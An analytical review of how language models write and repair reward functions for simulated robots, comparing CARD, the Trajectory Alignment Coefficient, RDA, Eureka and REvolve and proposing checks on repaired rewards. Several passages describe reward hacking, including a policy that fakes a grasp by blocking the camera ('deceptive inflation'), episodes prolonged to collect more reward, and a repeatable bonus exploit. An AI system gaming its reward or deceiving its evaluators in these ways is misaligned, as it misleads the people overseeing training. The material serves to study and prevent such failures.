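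Run length causes another problem. Many simulators end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward in total. To correct for this, CARD compares the average reward per step. But the learner maximizes the total, with later rewards discounted. Suppose a successful run lasts 100 steps and collects 1.5 on each, while a failed run lasts 500 steps and collects 1 on each. The success has the higher average, so CARD counts the pair as correct. But with the discount factor of 0.99 that Sun and colleagues use on half of their tasks, the discounted total is about 95 for the success and about 99 for the failure, so the learner does better by prolonging the episode than by succeeding.

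The check also can't detect an exploit that no stored run contains. In the repaired cube reward, the robot earns 7 when the cube enters the box. If the code gives this bonus at every entry, the robot can lift the cube out and put it back in to earn it again. With three entries it earns 21, more than any stored run. All nine stored pairs are still in the right order, because no earlier policy had behaved this way.

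CARD adds new runs to its store after each training run, so the exploit may turn up there in the next round. But if the cube is in the box at the end, the simulator will mark the run as a success, and the check will favour rewards that encourage the exploit. Comparing successes with failures can't reveal an error in the success test itself.

### Ranking by a person's preferences

A person can rank the stored runs instead. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward agrees with such a ranking. It compares pairs of runs and equals

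(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y those that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

If the person's only preference in the cube example is for successes over failures, the original reward scores (7 − 2)/9 = 0.56. Halving the holding component gives seven correct pairs, one wrong pair and one tie, which raises the score to 6/√(9 × 8) = 0.71. The reward with the larger finishing bonus scores 1.

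But a person may also care how the robot succeeded. Suppose they rank B first, C second and A third, because in run A the robot slammed the cube into the box. That adds three pairs, and the reward with the larger bonus gets two of them wrong. Its score falls to (10 − 2)/12 = 0.67, although it still separates successes from failures perfectly. A ranking can therefore include a preference that nobody wrote into the instruction or the success test.

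The coefficient compares total discounted rewards, as the learner does, so it would count the dawdling run above as a mistake. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Under the paper's conditions, neither does adding the kind of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described.

Software can also compare policies that behave differently from one run to the next. In one of the paper's examples, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Someone who thinks the parked car should rank higher would have to set the crash penalty above 90. Looking at a single safe trip or crash would not have exposed the problem, because the reward correctly ranks a safe trip above a crash.

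Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between finished rewards for a small grid task. With the coefficient, the practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often, and 82% of them preferred working with it.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners themselves tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and marked the better run in each of 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Five saw the total reward for both runs in each pair, and the other six saw those totals and the coefficient.

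Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. With so few people, an average can hide large differences between participants. The second group's average had a standard error of 20 percentage points. If that error describes the spread among the five participants, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The coefficient seems to have helped more people find a reward that worked.

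Both groups had enough evidence to spot a misplaced pair, so the single summary number itself was apparently useful. Tuning was still laborious. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

When the stored runs are too similar, a person's ranking can miss flaws in a reward, just as CARD's success flags can. The landing study therefore collected runs from agents trained on different rewards. This makes the set more likely to include an exploit, but a new reward can still produce behaviour that none of the earlier ones did.

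### From video to written feedback

To judge new behaviour, software has to look at what the new policy does. In *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024), Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, for this. They gave it a YouTube clip of an animal or athlete and a recording of the robot, and it described how the robot's movement should change to match the clip. GPT-4o then revised the reward code. The five skills included a spider's walk, a human run and a dog's hop.

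The researchers also tried the same loop with a person writing the comparison, and the results were similar. This is encouraging for Text2Reward's kind of feedback, though Gemini had an easier task than someone who watches only the robot. The clip showed the desired movement, so Gemini didn't have to work out from a sentence what good behaviour looks like.

### The Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system from Meta that works from a written instruction alone. The Reward Design Agent, or RDA, uses GPT-5 to write the rewards, judge the videos and make the repairs:

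1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into about five subtasks for a simple job and about ten for a long one.
2. It writes four or eight rewards, with components that correspond to the subtasks, and RDA trains a policy on each.
3. RDA records three runs of each policy. For each run, GPT-5 receives images, the reward code and the value of every reward component over time. It describes what the robot does in each subtask, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
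4. RDA averages the scores, and the candidate with the highest average wins.
5. GPT-5 may reword one subtask that contributed to bad behaviour. It then writes new versions of the winning reward, each with one modification aimed at the main failures.

RDA runs five such rounds. Allowing only one modification per revision should make GPT-5 less likely to delete an earlier fix, as GPT-4 did in Eureka's humanoid exchange. RDA also keeps the number of subtasks constant after the first round, so GPT-5 can add a forgotten requirement only by rewording an existing subtask.

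Averaging the scores can hide an important failure. In a task with seven subtasks, a robot that fails one completely and performs the other six perfectly scores 0.86. It would beat a robot that does all seven subtasks acceptably but imperfectly, even if the failed subtask was the only one the user cared about.

### Pushing a package with both hands

In the main example, a humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. An early policy got the package moving by leaning on it with its upper body. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package 0.5, explained that the hand contact was weak and uneven, and reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms. It then made the reward for moving the package depend on the hand that was doing less. Condensed, the change was:

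```
both_hands  = min(left_contact, right_contact)
box_forward = box_forward * both_hands
progress    = progress * both_hands
```

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their minimum is 0.1. Under the minimum, pushing with one hand loses nine-tenths of the reward for moving the package.

By the second round, the robot delivered the package every time, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Further rounds raised that score to 0.68. The success rate alone couldn't have guided these later repairs, because it had already reached its maximum.

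The new code, however, scores each hand by its distance from a single point in the middle of the package's rear face, not by whether it touches the package. A hand that hovers 2 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.9, while two palms pressed firmly against the package, each 20 centimetres to the side of the point, score only about 0.36. The term therefore rewards keeping both hands near the centre, which only roughly matches the subtask.

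GPT-5's review also describes a package that came to rest close to the target and stayed there for almost 200 steps without counting as delivered. GPT-5 attributed this to inexact placement, but the first reward that Lee and colleagues print suggests another reason. Success ends the episode and earns 8 once, while the other components can together earn up to 1.1 on every step. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.98, a steady reward of r per step is worth about 50r, while finishing is worth 8 + r. Waiting just outside the target is therefore worth more than finishing whenever r exceeds about 0.16.

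Wang and colleagues call this problem reward flooding. The component names in the review differ from those in the printed code, so the two may come from different candidates, and the calculation may not explain this robot's behaviour. It still shows how a judge can describe a behaviour correctly and miss a cause in the reward.

The printed reward also contains a wrong variable. A component for standing upright compares the height of the pelvis with 1.65 metres, the simulator's figure for the robot's standing height. A robot with its pelvis that high would be about three metres tall. With the pelvis at 1 metre, the component is about 0.00003, so it gives the robot practically no incentive to stand up. GPT-5 didn't mention this in its notes on the revision, although it had a reward function available when it wrote them and the review describes a robot that crouched throughout.

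Giving GPT-5 the reward values may even make this kind of flaw harder to find. GPT-5 is prompted to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. It cited the hand-contact component as evidence about contact, but that component only measures position. If a component called forward speed actually measured vertical speed, its high values could lead GPT-5 to conclude that a jumping robot was running well.

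### Comparison with Eureka

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with their own version of Eureka, which used GPT-5, the same instructions and the same training budget. Eureka received the success rate and statistics for each reward component, but no images. The comparison covered 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. The benchmarks' own tests determined the success rate. For the alignment score, GPT-4.1 rated how well the robot followed the instruction in videos of each policy.

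| Rewards from | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Benchmark designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

RDA had a higher success rate than Eureka on the tabletop tasks only because of one task, plugging in a charger, where RDA succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka's average success rate was slightly higher, 0.95 against 0.92, and RDA did clearly worse at stacking cubes and inserting a peg.

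The humanoid tasks differ much more from one another:

| Humanoid task | RDA: alignment | Eureka: alignment | RDA: success | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Delivering the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Opening a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The package task is the best evidence for judging by video. Both systems almost always got the package to its target, but Eureka's humanoid threw it, although the instruction had asked for continuous contact. Eureka's success rate didn't measure contact. In a tabletop task, standing a peg upright, both systems also succeeded every time, but RDA's alignment score was 1.00 and Eureka's was 0.46.

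The benchmark designers' low alignment scores are less informative because the designers had never seen the requirements that GPT-4.1 was checking. Those requirements came from humanoid instructions that Lee and colleagues wrote themselves.

To find out which part of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added its parts to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the charger and package tasks. Starting each training run from the previous round's best policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35 and success from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding the visual review raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. The benefit of splitting the task into subtasks is doubtful. It raised success to 1.00 in this comparison, but the main results for the same two tasks are 0.67 and 1.00, which average 0.83, the same as without subtasks. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gain from the visual review.

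Even with the review, the system needs to search over several candidates per round. With one candidate, the full system reached an alignment of only 0.46 and a success rate of 0.20. These rose to 0.58 and 0.51 with two candidates, and to 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. Every candidate needs its own training run, so a complete search took 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

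### A model that scores another model's choices

GPT-4.1's ratings are the only evidence that RDA follows instructions better. Lee and colleagues chose it over GPT-5 to reduce bias between the system and its evaluator. GPT-4.1 also saw only the instruction and the video, not the reward values that might mislead GPT-5. For each task, it rated five videos from each of three training runs, four times per video, for a total of 60 ratings.

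Grading with a different model from the one that selected the candidates doesn't make the grades independent. RDA keeps the candidates that look best to one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then grades them on how they look. If both models overlook the same fault, RDA benefits and Eureka doesn't, because Eureka selects by success rate. On the humanoid tasks, each system did better on the measure closest to the one it used for selection. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4.1's ratings with people's.

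Their charts do allow a partial check, because the benchmarks test whether the robot reached its goal, and GPT-4.1 was told to give the top two of its five grades only to videos in which the robot did so.

| Policy | GPT-4.1's alignment score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RDA, basketball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RDA, plugging in a charger | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Benchmark designers' reward, rolling a ball | 0.04 | 0.37 |

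In basketball, GPT-4.1 gave nearly all of RDA's videos the top grade, but the benchmark recorded no successes. The success test is unlikely to be wrong, since Lee and colleagues themselves observe that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it into the goal. Basketball accounts for more than half of RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks. If GPT-4.1 had given those videos the lowest grade, RDA's average would have been 0.45, just below Eureka's 0.47, although Eureka's basketball score may also be too high.

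The charger task produces a different kind of error. The charger counts as plugged in only when it is within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to see in a video of the whole scene. If the rated videos were typical, GPT-4.1 mistakenly gave top grades to about a third of them. A simulator can measure this distance exactly, so there is no reason to have a model judge it from images.

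The grades for the ball-rolling policy suggest that GPT-4.1 can also be too strict. It gave almost every video the lowest grade, though the robot reached the goal in more than a third of its attempts. GPT-4.1 may have missed these successes or marked the robot down for how it rolled the ball.

These are the most conspicuous disagreements in one set of experiments, so they don't give a general error rate for vision-language models. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may detect more, but missed frames will remain a problem for any model that samples a video. GPT-5 received 20 images per query, and a humanoid episode can last 500 steps. If the images are evenly spaced, about 25 steps pass between images, which may be long enough for a robot to kick the package without any image showing it.

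## Checking that a repair held and dividing the work

A reviewer who approves a repair after watching one video can be misled even if they see every frame, so the repair also needs checks that use different evidence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes simulated robots that OpenAI and DeepMind trained on people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

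### A grasp that worked only on camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe the training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A rater compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot trains on the network's output. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the rater picks the first is

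e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Raters judge a clip by how it looks, so a convincing fake can get a higher reward than a real attempt. Suppose a real attempt to grasp an object succeeds in 60% of clips, because objects slip, while a hand held in front of the object looks like a successful grasp in 95%. When a rater compares one clip of each kind, the fake looks better 38% of the time, the real attempt looks better 3% of the time, and the rest are ties.

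*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this problem in theory and calls it deceptive inflation. Training on what looks good to a human observer can produce behaviour that looks better than it is. The paper also discusses modelling what the human evaluators believe as a possible remedy. OpenAI doesn't say how often its robot used the trick, so neither source shows how common the problem is.

OpenAI solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. A second camera far enough from the first could also have exposed the gap. A gap of 5 centimetres along a distant camera's line of sight is invisible to that camera. A camera viewing from an angle θ to that line shows the gap as 5·sin θ centimetres, which is 0.9 centimetres at 10° and the full 5 at 90°.

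Reward code is less vulnerable to this trick because it usually reads positions from the simulator, so a term for the distance between the fingers and the object has the same value from every camera angle. But a reviewer may still see what looks like a grasp and stop commenting. The risk grows when people or a vision-language model choose among many policies by appearance, because a larger set is more likely to include one that looks good only from the angle shown.

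Old judgements also go out of date as the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains more generally that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a bad policy, because training takes the policy into situations the data doesn't represent well. The paper is about reward models, but CARD's ranking check on stored runs has the same limit, so a repaired reward that passes the check still needs a training run.

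### Rewards that fit only one training setup

A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could.

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

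Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under the reward differed from the best policy for the true score. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judged how good each situation was in itself, whereas the learner adds up rewards over time. These invented numbers show how that goes wrong:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
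|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.75 |
| Neither | 1 |

This order can reward an agent more for never eating, even though it looks sensible. Suppose the food and water are in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid, six moves apart. An agent that walks to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, walks back and drinks earns about 3 + 10 − 6 + 0.5 = 7.5 in 23 steps, or 0.33 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step.

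Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. By the paper's definition, a reward is overfitted if another reward does worse in the setup where the designer developed the first one, but better across a wider range of setups. For example, suppose reward A succeeds 95% of the time with the designer's algorithm but averages 40% across several algorithms, while reward B succeeds 90% of the time with the designer's algorithm and averages 85% across the same several. Reward A is overfitted, although the designer would have had good reason to prefer it.

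To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues ran computer experiments on the same kind of grid, with a pool of 5,196 possible reward functions. They varied the learning rate, the discount factor and the algorithm, usually training ten agents for each combination. When they ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, the rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups. A grid with four reward values is much simpler than a humanoid robot, so the effect on robots could be larger or smaller.

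Eureka's results are open to the same doubt. Ma and colleagues trained all the final rewards for a task with the same algorithm and settings, chosen to make the human experts' rewards work well. This favoured the human rewards in the comparison, but Eureka's search still selected rewards for how they performed in a particular setup, and another algorithm might rank them differently. Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward, which tests for luck but not for overfitting to the setup. Such overfitting does little harm unless the setup changes, as when someone reuses the reward with a newer algorithm or uses it to compare two algorithms.

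### Flaws that appear on a physical robot

Some faults have no visible effect in simulation. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the standard rewards for their simulated robots. They did this because raters can't see torque, so a reward that includes it doesn't represent their preferences well. On a real robot, though, high torques can strain the motors. The simulator can record torques, so software rather than a viewer should check them.

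A real robot also has to estimate things that a simulator provides exactly. Xie and colleagues ran Text2Reward policies on a physical arm that picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another. A depth camera and an image-segmentation model estimated the cubes' positions from a partial view. The policies needed minor calibration, and the team added random noise to help them cope with the change from simulation. Their evidence consists of images and videos, which show that the transfer can work but not how reliably.

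*REvolve* cites a further example, *DrEureka* (2024), which shares several authors with *Eureka* and applied this approach to a four-legged robot that had to balance. Testing on hardware is valuable because real friction, delays and sensor errors can reveal that a policy depends on the simulator's physics. It should come after the cheaper checks, since a fall can damage the robot.

### Six checks on a repaired reward

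The failures above suggest the following checks. The first four need no new training beyond the policy that the repair has already produced.

| Check | What to do | Extra policies to train |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new code | Run both rewards on the same states and compare each component | 0 |
| Other camera angles | Record the same rollouts from the side and from above | 0 |
| Rare starting states | Start the robot off balance, or put objects at the edge of its reach | 0 |
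| A separate measure | Calculate something that played no part in choosing the reward, such as falls or peak torque | 0 |
| New seeds | Repeat the training with different random numbers | about 5 |
| Another algorithm | Train on the same reward with a different algorithm or different settings | about 5 |

The code comparison should look at values as well as names, because a component can keep its name while its formula changes. It also helps to turn every comment into a small test that all later versions must pass. In Eureka's human-feedback exchange, where the model deleted the penalty for a low torso, the complaint about the duck walk could have become this test:

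```
# same movement, different torso height
assert reward(torso_height=1.2) > reward(torso_height=0.8)
```

The fourth reward in that exchange has no term for height, so the two sides would be equal and the test would fail before anyone trained a policy. Passing the test doesn't prove that the robot will stand up straight, since another term may outweigh the one for height.

Finding rare failures takes more rollouts than a person can comfortably watch. If a robot falls in one run out of twenty, someone who watches three runs has a 14% chance of seeing a fall. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Software can run several hundred rollouts from unusual starting states and pick out the worst few for a person to watch. Booth and colleagues describe a related tool, by He and Dragan (2021), that finds environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

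The separate measure has to stay out of the reward search. Once a system selects rewards by it or sends it to the language model, the search can start to exploit it, and the reviewer needs a new measure.

Repeating the training protects against a lucky run. If a reward produces a good policy only half the time, a single retraining will succeed half the time, but five in a row will succeed only 3% of the time. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, so a costly or dangerous application needs more runs.

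A failure with another algorithm is harder to interpret, because the new algorithm may just need different settings. A team that doesn't expect to change its training setup can skip this check.

### People in place of the fitness function

These checks happen after a repair is finished. In REvolve, people also decide during the search which rewards to keep. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues tested it on three tasks in which good behaviour is hard to put into a formula: driving a simulated car, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a five-fingered hand.

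GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 rewards in each of seven generations, and the system trains a policy on each reward. Ten raters per generation then each compare 20 pairs of videos, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. Each video lasts about 30 to 40 seconds, much longer than Christiano and colleagues' clips, so a rater can see whether the car drives smoothly over a stretch of road.

REvolve turns the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, the expected score of A is

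E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and after the comparison A's rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win between two policies rated 1500 therefore moves them to 1516 and 1484. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points.

Raters also tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs improvement, and a template turns the ticks into text for GPT-4. This is quick and keeps the wording consistent, but a fault that has no box won't reach the model. GPT-4 then either changes one component of an existing reward or combines components from two rewards. REvolve divides the rewards into 13 groups, and a new reward joins a group only if its rating is at least the group's average. REvolve can therefore return to good components from older rewards, while Eureka builds only on the latest winning reward.

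Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with Eureka, running both with the same kind of human feedback and also with automatic feedback and written fitness functions. They scored all the final policies on those fitness functions. REvolve with human feedback had the highest score of any trained policy on all three tasks, even though people had selected its rewards without using these functions. For the humanoid and the hand, the automatic feedback contained little detail about what went wrong, which may be why it helped less. The experiments used only two random seeds because of the cost, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

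Raters who had taken no part in the search then compared the final policies. The last column converts the difference in ratings into the share of comparisons that REvolve is expected to win, counting a tie as half a win.

| Task | REvolve | Eureka with human feedback | Expected share for REvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1499 | 61% |
| Humanoid | 1586 | 1557 | 54% |
| Opening a door | 1594 | 1522 | 60% |

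Using new raters was a good precaution because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the tastes of the people who guided the search. REvolve is rated higher on every task, but its 29-point lead on the humanoid task is weak evidence, because a single win between two equally rated policies opens a gap of 32 points.

Hazra and colleagues also trained new policies on the best driving rewards in two unfamiliar environments. In the one with heavier traffic, REvolve's car had a fitness score of 0.68, not far below the 0.75 of a human driver. But its drives lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. Eureka's car lasted 99 steps. The fitness score gives a lot of credit for speed and position on the road, which apparently obscures how early the drives ended, so it helps to count the steps as well. The reward may not be the cause, since Hazra and colleagues suggest that the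 car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming traffic. If so, another round of comments on the reward would not fix the problem.

### What each budget buys

Training the policies is the slowest part of a search. Xie and colleagues report that training one policy on the ManiSkill2 tasks took between half an hour and 10 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The table applies those times to the other systems.

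| Procedure | Policies | Human input during the search | Machine time at 0.5 hours each | Machine time at 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka's human-feedback exchange | 5 | 4 comments | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| One standard Eureka search | up to 80 | none | 40 hours | 800 hours |
| One REvolve search | 112 | 1,400 comparisons | 56 hours | 1,120 hours |
| Five standard Eureka searches | up to 400 | none | 200 hours | 4,000 hours |

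These figures only illustrate the scale. The Eureka numbers are upper limits, because some of the generated code doesn't run. Eureka used a much faster simulator. Its search took less than a day on eight processors, or under 2.4 processor-hours per policy if all 80 rewards ran. REvolve's driving policies took far longer. One generation of 16 needed about 50 hours on 16 processors, so seven generations took roughly two weeks.

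The human-feedback exchange uses a sixteenth as much training as one standard search but doesn't necessarily finish sooner. With enough machines, Eureka can train all 16 candidates in a round at the same time, so five rounds take about as long as training five policies one after another. The person giving feedback also has to come back after each training run, which may mean waiting overnight.

Five policies and four comments are enough to correct visible faults that a person can name, but not to tell whether a different reward would have worked better or whether the last policy was lucky. A search with 80 candidates explores many more rewards, but it needs a trustworthy fitness function. Repeating the search five times reduces the risk of an unlucky search. If the fitness function is wrong, though, all five searches will err in the same way.

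REvolve's extra human input is small next to its computing. If raters watch both videos of a pair one after the other, 1,400 comparisons take 23 to 31 hours. The driving search used 5,600 processor-hours, or around 200 for every hour of watching. The gap was much smaller in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated $25 of computing for an Atari game and $36 of labour for about 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage. Their method trains a single policy while people compare clips, whereas REvolve restarts training for every new reward.

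### Where a person's time helps most

Writing the first draft of a reward is now a poor use of an expert's time on many tasks. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. Training it on about 900 human comparisons instead took less than an hour of a person's time and produced a more elegant flip. In 2023, Text2Reward taught Hopper to backflip from a written instruction, without human feedback. Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts and judged all of them successful, but they didn't compare the style of the flips with OpenAI's.

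People can still contribute a lot before the search by saying which quantities matter. Eureka improved on experts' rewards even when those rewards were poor, and Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables are relevant but are worse at turning them into a reward. An engineer could therefore spend ten minutes listing variables such as torso height, foot contact and torque, and let the search set the weights.

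The next good time to watch rollouts is after the first round, when a standard Eureka search has trained at most 16 policies and has up to 64 left to train. Watching three rollouts from each of the top three policies takes under five minutes if each lasts 30 seconds. If the viewer sees that the fitness function favours a hop, stopping to correct it avoids up to 80% of the planned training, or between 32 and 640 machine-hours at Text2Reward's speeds.

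In later rounds, software can run the code tests and measure falls and torque without a person. Someone needs to step in when a test fails for no obvious reason or when the candidates differ in a way that no measure captures. Before the team accepts the final policy, someone who hasn't followed the search should watch its worst rollouts from at least two angles. A newcomer is more likely to object to an odd gait that the team has got used to over several rounds.
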